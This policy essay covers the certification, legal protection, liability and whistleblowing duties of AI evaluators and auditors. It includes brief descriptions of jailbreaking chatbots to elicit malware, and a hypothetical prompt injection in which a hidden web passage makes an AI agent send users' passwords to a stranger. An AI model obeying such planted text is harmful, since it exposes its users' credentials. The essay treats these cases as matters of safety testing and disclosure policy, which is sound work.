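Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, recommends sampling what a model does when it has no reason to suspect a test. Steinhardt objects that samples of ordinary use don't let evaluators anticipate new problems. Evaluators probably need both samples and tests, because records of real use can show whether the tests were realistic, and tests can expose a danger before anyone is hurt. An exam could check whether a candidate understands this problem, but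 not whether she can solve it.

### What existing certificates cover

AI auditing already has several standards and credentials. The international committee responsible for AI standards has published more than 20, according to the Business Software Alliance. The best-known schemes certify quite different things:

| Scheme | Who it applies to | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company that develops or uses AI | Its management system: policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews |
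| ISO/IEC 42006 | A firm that certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the firm is competent and impartial enough to do so |
| Advanced in AI Audit, from the professional association ISACA | A person who already holds an auditing or accounting qualification | Knowledge of AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques |
| ForHumanity's auditor certificates | A person who has trained on the nonprofit's audit criteria | Knowledge of those criteria and how to apply them |
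| International Association of Algorithmic Auditors | Individual auditors | A code of conduct and training, with certification planned when the group began in 2023 |

None of these is evidence that a particular model is safe. Under the two ISO standards, an accreditation body checks the certifying firm, the firm checks the company's management system, and the company checks its own model. A company could assign responsibilities clearly, review its risks every month and still release a model that helps people make weapons. TÜV Rheinland found PIP's paperwork in order while the company was filling implants with industrial silicone.

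Customers can use ISO/IEC 42001 certification to check whether anyone at a company is responsible for AI risks, but it is misleading for the company to advertise the certificate as proof that its product is safe.

Certificates for individuals have a similar limit. Someone who passes ISACA's exam has shown she knows the material, but she may never have tried to get past a frontier model's safeguards. An excellent tester might fail the exam because she has never worked as an auditor.

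The founders of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors included Shea Brown and Gemma Galdon-Clavell, who both run firms that sell AI audits. According to *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (Matsakis, 2023), they wanted auditors to answer to the public or a regulator, not to the company under examination, and wanted audits to cover how people use an algorithm in practice. Their focus on auditors' conduct was sensible, because auditors can agree on a rule against hiding a conflict of interest long before they agree on how to test for deception.

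### What researchers mean by an audit

Published research offers little agreement on which to base a certification exam. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews work on audits that look beyond the model to how the parts of an AI system fit together and how people use it. For example, a model might read skin photographs very accurately, but a clinic's software could still attach its answer to the wrong patient.

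The reviewers screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that dealt with such audits. Nearly two-thirds (65.5%) proposed or described an approach instead of applying an existing one. Together, the documents set out to assess 33 qualities, including accuracy, fairness and trust, and one document listed 18. Some confused the model with the whole system. One study, for example, claimed to audit systems for detecting melanoma but measured only the models' accuracy.

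Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Only 44.8% used the word "auditor", mostly without explaining what qualifications the auditor should have. Davis and colleagues note that outside auditors in the aerospace industry, by contrast, must complete specified training. Nearly three-quarters of the documents relied on an internal approach, often because outsiders could not get the data or other access they needed. Davis and colleagues concluded that most of these audits were closer to evaluations.

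An examiner who wanted to ask for the one correct way to audit an AI system would get little help from these 58 documents. But the review covers only one kind of audit, and the reviewers searched in November 2024, before most of the work on frontier developers described above. They relied mainly on academic databases and left out standards published by ISO and the engineering institute IEEE. Fewer than 30% of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI. Academic researchers also have good reasons to propose new methods instead of repeating old ones, so practising auditors may agree with each other more than the review suggests.

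### New York City's hiring audits

New York City required audits before auditors had agreed on standards. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 200 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 14%, and the impact ratio for women is 14 divided by 20, or 0.7. Two auditors with the same data should get the same answer. However, the law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

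When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it does not capture how scores are spread across the rest of the range. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview, and auditors who agree to use this measure would still miss the discrimination.

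The rules also leave much of the audit to the auditor's judgement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that auditors largely decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) found problems with the reliability of the data, the range of demographic groups covered and the measures themselves.

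Practising auditors have filled some of these gaps. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for checking whether a tool meets the law's requirements. It treats a company's governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for a rigorous bias calculation. This is a modest example of standards developing through practice, as supporters of early licensing predict.

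But the law has produced less auditing than one might have hoped. Auditors published only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months, according to research cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). The student investigators in *Null Compliance* found similarly few. Penalties start at just $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

Enforcement has been weak too. In a December 2025 audit, New York's State Comptroller called the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI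 Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Both sides can find support in this law. Objectors can point out that lawmakers fixed its measure too early and too narrowly. But the law's biggest failure was that few audits were published, and waiting for better methods would not have made employers comply. Auditors' knowledge had little to do with that failure, since anyone competent in basic statistics can calculate an impact ratio.

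### What an exam could test now

A licensing body doesn't need to settle how dangerous AI is before it can test whether someone is a careful evaluator. It could give candidates practical problems like these:

| Subject | Problem | What a good candidate would do |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | A report claims a failure rate below 0.1% after 3,000 clean trials | Notice that the tester asked 30 questions 100 times each, and reject the claim |
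| Test design | A developer claims its model can't help a beginner hack a network | Define "beginner" and "help", and fix the tasks, tools and number of attempts before testing |
| Security handling | A colleague wants to put an app online that uses a developer's access key | Check the login, limit spending and keep the key where the app's AI agent can't reveal it |
| Evidence | A checklist shows that every safety test finished before launch | Ask for the original logs and find the test that finished two days late |
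| Ethics | A developer offers six more weeks of access if the evaluator drops a criticism | Refuse, keep a record of the offer and report it to the supervisor |

Candidates could then spend several days examining a simulated company with planted faults and write a report. Examiners would mark them down for missing a fault and for claiming more than their evidence supported. If Curran's neighbour passed, she would be qualified to do at least some of the work.

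The general licence could last about five years, because statistics and the rules of evidence change slowly. Skills in attacking safeguards, getting the best performance out of a model and detecting when a model recognises a test go out of date much faster. The licensing body could cover these with separate one-year endorsements, renewed only if the evaluator passed a practical test on a recent model. Biology and cybersecurity would need their own endorsements, since an expert in one may know little about the other.

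The licence should not certify that its holder can judge the overall risk of a catastrophe. Licensed evaluators could still give an opinion on that risk, but their reports should separate the opinion from the measured results. Otherwise readers might give a guess the same weight as a failure rate.

Most people who know enough to write and mark the first exam work for AI developers or existing evaluators, and either group could write questions that favour its own methods. So accountants, statisticians and security specialists should help write it. New York let some established accountants skip its first exam in 1896, but established AI evaluators should have to take theirs, partly because experts' mistakes would help reveal bad questions.

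### How to find out whether the exam works

A trial could show whether the certification exam measures skill at evaluating AI systems. The licensing body might recruit 60 people, including AI evaluators, accountants and security testers, and have them take the exam. Each would then get the same access to the same AI system, in which the examiners had secretly planted ten faults. If the top third in the exam found seven faults on average and the bottom third found three, the exam would be measuring a useful skill. If both groups found about five, the Chamber and TechNet would be right that certification is premature, at least for that exam.

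The same 60 people could also read a complete file of evidence and judge whether it supported a developer's claim that its model posed a low risk of catastrophe. If 35 said yes and 25 said no, the licensing body would have good reason to leave such judgements out of the exam. If 55 gave the same answer, it could consider including them, though experts with similar training can make the same mistake.

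A further check would compare evaluators' predictions with what happens after a product's release. Evaluators could estimate how often a chatbot would give dangerous medical advice over the next six months, and an independent team could then count the failures in a random sample of conversations. This would work only for fairly common failures, but it would show how well test results predict behavior in real use. California has until January 2028 to set its criteria for IVOs, so there is enough time to run small versions of both trials first.

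## What legal protection and liability should evaluators have?

A company can sue an evaluator even if she is qualified and tested its system carefully. Yet an evaluator who carelessly declares a dangerous system safe can owe nothing to most of the people who relied on her. Safe harbours are meant to protect careful evaluators from lawsuits, and liability is meant to hold careless ones responsible. But too broad a safe harbour would also protect careless evaluators, and too much liability would deter careful ones from doing the work.

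### The legal risks of testing

Suppose a university researcher pays $20 a month for a chatbot and wants to know whether it will write malicious software. She sends it 500 requests, many of them worded to get around its safeguards, a technique called jailbreaking.

The evaluator has probably broken the terms of use she accepted when she opened her account. The company could sue her for breach of contract, but it is much more likely to close the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended the accounts of people doing research in the public interest. The artist Reid Southen, who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator copied other people's work, lost several accounts without a refund. Midjourney then added a threat of legal action to its terms.

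Longpre and colleagues found that the risk also leads some researchers to choose milder subjects or share their results only with close contacts. They based this on informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with their research, so they could not tell how many others had given up.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and lets a company sue, usually only if it lost at least $5,000. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Act but left open whether a limit written only in a contract can make access unauthorised. A researcher who uses her own account is therefore safer than one who uses a stolen password, but she may still violate the Act if she breaks the company's terms of service.

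Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. An AI company might claim that its safeguards are such a lock.

Trade-secret law is mainly a risk for invited evaluators, who have promised to keep what they see confidential. An outsider who infers something from a chatbot's answers has generally not stolen a trade secret, although the terms of use may prohibit this.

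An evaluator who publishes her findings may be sued for defamation or product disparagement. In 1970 *Consumer Reports* wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued, and the trial judge ruled for the company after finding that the sound had moved along the wall. The magazine won in the Supreme Court in 1984 because it had not knowingly or recklessly published a falsehood. A small nonprofit might not survive 14 years between an article and a final judgment, even if it was sure to win.

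A model's outputs can also create legal risks. A tester who gets an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime, whatever her reason. Possessing working malware is less likely to be illegal, but she could face serious legal trouble if it spread beyond her computer.

### The position in the United States

In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, researchers must be testing for a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to make systems safer. The department also said that breaking a website's terms of service is not enough on its own for a charge. The policy does not protect people who find a flaw and demand money to keep quiet.

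This policy only partly helps the researcher with the chatbot. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. It covers security flaws, but it is unclear whether racist answers or bad medical advice would count. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

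Researchers also asked for an exemption from section 1201 to test whether AI systems are trustworthy. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against it, mostly because the research probably doesn't break that law. Someone who opens a second account after a ban still enters a valid password. A limit on how fast people can send requests controls how they use a system, not whether they can access it. A company's software processes a jailbreak like any other request, so on the evidence presented, the researcher hasn't bypassed a digital lock.

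The office concluded that the real obstacle was companies' control of their own services, which an exemption would not change. It also worried that granting an exemption would imply that research without one was illegal. NTIA, which advised the office, supported an exemption. It agreed with the office about accounts and rate limits, but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions could break the law.

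The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, accepted the recommendation in full that October, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The researchers didn't get their exemption, but they gained a useful official opinion that most of their methods are outside section 1201, although courts don't have to follow it. The head of the Copyright Office suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with the problem, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

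### What a safe harbour would promise

Longpre and colleagues propose two promises that AI companies could make without new legislation. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its published rules, and would treat their work as authorised under computer-misuse law. The researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, avoid damaging anything and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

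The second is a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts. This is harder because a criminal and a researcher may send the same requests. A university or nonprofit could vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Or the company could suspend suspicious accounts as usual but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with an independent reviewer.

A company's promise can't protect anyone from prosecution, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, create a legal safe harbour. The promise also doesn't bind other companies. If a bank invites people to test a chatbot it built on OpenAI's model, OpenAI could still close the testers' accounts.

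More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also supported one, comparing it to the protection that many companies already give people who test their computer security. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), Klyman, Longpre and colleagues wanted policymakers to require safe harbours if companies did not adopt them voluntarily.

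For evaluators working inside a company, the promise can go in their contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the contract list the protected activities, explain when protection ends, and set out what happens if a court demands the evaluator's records.

### What companies have promised since

Klyman and colleagues studied seven developers and found that none fully protected outside research. Some improved after seeing the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on "model issues" that follows its rules. Anthropic began paying people who found ways to jailbreak its models on especially dangerous subjects.

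The newer programmes are still narrow. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began a public programme that rewards people for reporting safety problems. These include ways to hijack an AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. The programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes invites people to look for particular kinds.

The May 2026 rules for Anthropic's security programme cover flaws in its infrastructure and code, but exclude jailbreaks and harmful answers. People can report those by email, but the safe harbour covers only vulnerability research under the programme's rules, so someone who jailbreaks a model can't safely rely on it. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, much as it did under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025). The protection is therefore weakest when a researcher's findings have embarrassed the company, which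 is when she most needs it.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty*, which covers biological risks, give selected testers more freedom to attack the companies' models in exchange for signing non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy is reasonable when a tester finds a way to get weapons instructions, but it leaves the public relying on the company to disclose how serious the problem was.

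HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is a better template. A company that adopts it protects good-faith testing for any potential flaw or "unintended outcome", which would include bad medical advice. The company promises not to sue, waives terms of use that would restrict the testing, and agrees to confirm that the work was in good faith if someone else sues. Researchers lose protection if they hold back findings until someone pays, take sensitive data or use the work to build a competing product. HackerOne (2026) announced the template in January, and its customers can choose whether to adopt it.

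### Licence or conduct?

A safe harbour could protect either only licensed evaluators or anyone who behaves responsibly. For example, a student and a licensed auditor might each get a chatbot to write working malicious software. If the student tests it on an isolated computer, reports it and waits 90 days before publishing, while the auditor sells it, a rule based on licences would wrongly protect the auditor and not the student.

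Longpre and colleagues therefore prefer to judge testers by their conduct. Brundage and colleagues also make protection depend on testers following best practices, including responsible disclosure and not misusing sensitive information. A court could decide afterwards whether a tester had met the conditions.

If legal protection depends on a tester's conduct, she may not know whether she is protected until she has paid a lawyer. With a licence, she would know in advance. This matters most for work that would otherwise be a crime, such as testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images, because a sensible tester would not risk prosecution in the hope that a judge later approves. In November 2025 the British government announced a plan to let authorised testers run such tests.

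Legal protection for people who test public products should depend on how they behave, because requiring a licence would exclude many of the uninvited researchers who find faults that auditors miss. Lawmakers could allow only licensed or specifically authorised people to see confidential files or run tests that would otherwise be illegal, and those people would still lose their protection if they misbehaved. In both cases, someone other than the company whose system is tested should decide whether the tester acted in good faith.

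### To whom an auditor answers

An auditor's client can usually sue the auditor for careless work under their contract. Most of the people an AI audit is meant to reassure aren't parties to that contract, and two famous cases about accountants show why outsiders often can't sue.

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, had net assets of about $1 million. Stern was insolvent and had made up much of the money it listed as owed by customers. Touche supplied 32 signed copies of the balance sheet. It knew Stern would show them to lenders, but didn't know which ones. A finance company called Ultramares saw a copy, lent Stern money and lost it.

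In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim against the accounting firm Touche, for which a jury had awarded Ultramares about $187,000. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless mistake could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But third parties could still sue for fraud, and the court ordered a new trial on whether Touche had certified the accounts without genuinely believing them.

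*Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) reached a similar result in Britain. Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, whose audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, and then took it over. Caparo claimed that Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000 and sued the auditors. The House of Lords held that auditors report to the company and to its shareholders as a group, so that the shareholders can supervise the directors. The auditors owed no duty to someone using the accounts to decide whether to buy shares, even an existing shareholder.

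Legislators have changed these rules for some investors. Since 1933, buyers of newly issued American shares have been able to sue an auditor over false accounts in the registration documents, unless the auditor proves it took reasonable care. Other American investors can sue for fraud, and some states let a lender sue for negligence if the auditor knew the lender, or a small group of similar lenders, would rely on its work.

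Courts have been more willing to help people who suffer physical injuries than companies like Ultramares and Caparo, which lost money. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), an English court held that an inspector who certified a home-built plane owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt in a crash.

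An AI auditor who negligently certified a medical chatbot might therefore owe more to an injured patient than to an investor in the company that made it. No leading case has settled this. An auditor can reduce the uncertainty by stating in her report exactly what she checked, who may rely on it and when it expires, but she can't assume that a disclaimer will defeat an injured stranger's claim.

### Does liability make auditors careful?

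If an auditor never has to pay for a mistake, her main reasons to be careful are her conscience, her reputation and the risk of losing her licence. Liability adds a financial reason and gives the people she harmed some compensation. But a ruling may come too late to prevent much harm. A Paris court found TÜV Rheinland negligent over PIP's breast implants 11 years after inspectors uncovered the fraud.

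Brundage and colleagues worry about exposing auditors to too much liability. Auditors are usually much poorer than the companies they examine, so the threat of an enormous claim could lead them to refuse the most dangerous systems, which most need an audit. Brundage and colleagues also fear that a company could sue over an honest report that hurt its sales or share price.

Suppose an auditor charges $1 million to examine a model that could cause $1 billion of damage. If there is a 1% chance that a court makes her pay $100 million of that, her expected liability is $1 million, the same as her fee. She would have to refuse the job, charge much more or buy insurance, which may not be available.

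A cap on liability would make the work affordable for evaluators. If an evaluator who charges $1 million could never owe more than ten times her fee, a 1% chance of owing the maximum would have an expected cost of $100,000. German law limits what an auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence to €16 million, with no limit for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. AI evaluators could have a similar cap and compulsory insurance up to that amount. Companies should have no legal claim over an honest, carefully supported report just because they dislike it.

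### Should a passed audit protect the developer?

A cap on the auditor's liability is only fair if injured people can still recover the rest from the developer. Otherwise neither could be responsible, which Brundage and colleagues call a liability gap. If a model caused $50 million of harm, the developer could cite its clean audit and the auditor could invoke her safe harbour, leaving the victims with the whole loss.

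Protection in court would give companies a reason to accept audits, but also to look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in return for a shallow audit would make things worse for almost everyone. They think the case for protection is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not have prevented.

It makes more sense to treat an audit as evidence of reasonable care than to presume that a certified developer took it. The final version of California's SB 813 treats audits this way, after legislators dropped the presumption in the 2025 version. Suppose a chatbot's advice about drug doses harms a patient, and an auditor had tested that kind of advice on the same version a month earlier. The audit would be good evidence that the developer was careful. It would be weak evidence if the auditor had checked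 only cybersecurity, or if the developer had loosened the filters since. The developer should also have to disclose the full report to the court, including any warnings it ignored.

### When auditors must break confidentiality

Financial auditors may have to report a client to the government. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act sets out the steps for auditors of companies listed in the United States:

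1. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must work out whether one probably occurred and how it might affect the accounts. Unless it is clearly trivial, she must tell management and make sure the audit committee knows.
2. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not dealt with it properly, and she expects to resign or depart from her standard report as a result, she must report to the full board.
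3. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send her a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive, she has one more business day to send her own report to the SEC. Resigning doesn't excuse her.

The law also bars private lawsuits over the findings in a report an auditor sends to the SEC under these rules. Because the law requires her to send the report, she can't be accused of choosing to betray her client.

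AI evaluators have no equivalent protection. A federal law protects people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to an official in order to report a suspected violation of law, but a model can be very dangerous even when no one has broken the law. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger, but not evaluators who work for someone else.

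Charnock and colleagues recommend that contracts preserve whatever whistleblowing rights evaluators have. They also propose that evaluators raise serious concerns first with a senior employee responsible for safety, then with the board or another oversight body, and then with the government if the company fails to act. A contract could set deadlines for each stage, as section 10A does.

### A danger that the company disputes

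Suppose an evaluator is working inside a developer whose AI agent has 10,000 business customers. She finds that a short passage hidden in a web page can make the agent send a user's passwords to a stranger. The attack works in nine of 30 attempts.

She asks a colleague to repeat the test on a clean computer, saves the logs and lets only the two of them read the passage. That afternoon she shows it to the company's head of safety and recommends switching off the agent's web browsing. He objects that her test computer had unusual settings and that customers are safe.

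Part of this dispute is about facts, so they can settle it quickly. On Tuesday they repeat the test with three common customer settings, and the attack works with one of them. The company's records show that 400 customers use that setting. He now accepts that the flaw is real, but thinks criminals are unlikely to find it before engineers fix it on Friday.

Waiting could be a mistake even if the company is right. If switching off browsing until Friday would cost $2 million, and there is a 10% chance of an attack that costs customers $100 million, waiting has an expected cost of $10 million. The company could also switch off browsing for only the 400 exposed customers, which would cost much less. The evaluator should present both options to the board on Tuesday evening and ask for an answer by noon on Wednesday.

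If the board refuses or doesn't reply, she should report the flaw to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that helps coordinate responses to software flaws. She should send the passage only through a secure channel. If the agency can't get the company to act and customers remain exposed, she should warn them to switch off browsing without waiting the usual 90 days, because the danger may last only until Friday. Her warning should not include the passage or explain how the attack works.

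From Wednesday on, she could be breaking her contract. An unpaid researcher who found the same flaw would have a similar problem under Anthropic's security programme, whose rules ask people not to tell any third party until the company gives written permission. The rules set no deadline for giving it. She also couldn't count on a reward from OpenAI's programme, because the attack works less than half the time.

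A law could protect anyone who reasonably believes there is a serious and immediate danger, gives the company a short time to respond and then reports it in confidence to a designated agency. The protection should apply even if the report turns out to be wrong, as long as the person was honest and careful. Licensed evaluators should also have a duty to report, because those who depend on a company for access will find it easier to speak up if the law requires it. Protection for public warnings should be narrower, since a mistaken warning could cause panic and an overly detailed one could help attackers.

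### Testing the rules

AI companies could test whether safe harbours encourage useful research by introducing them at different times. If 40 companies planned to adopt HackerOne's template, a lottery could choose 20 to start six months before the others. Researchers could then compare how many serious flaws people reported to each group, how many accounts each group suspended by mistake and how much misuse each group detected. If the early group received more reports without detecting more misuse, developers without safe harbours would have little reason not to adopt them.

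A similar experiment could show how liability affects auditors. A regulator could invite 30 firms to bid on auditing the same system, offering ten of them no liability, ten liability capped at ten times the fee, and ten unlimited liability. It could then compare the number of bids and their prices to see how many firms each rule drives away. To measure how carefully firms work under each rule, the regulator could hire several bidders from each group, hide faults in the system and count how many each firm found.

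Practising reporting rules is more important than collecting statistics. Twice a year, companies, evaluators and the responsible agency could rehearse how they would handle a disputed danger, using an invented flaw and a deadline. If the evaluator spent the first two days finding out whom she was allowed to tell, they would know to rewrite the contract's terms on disclosure.
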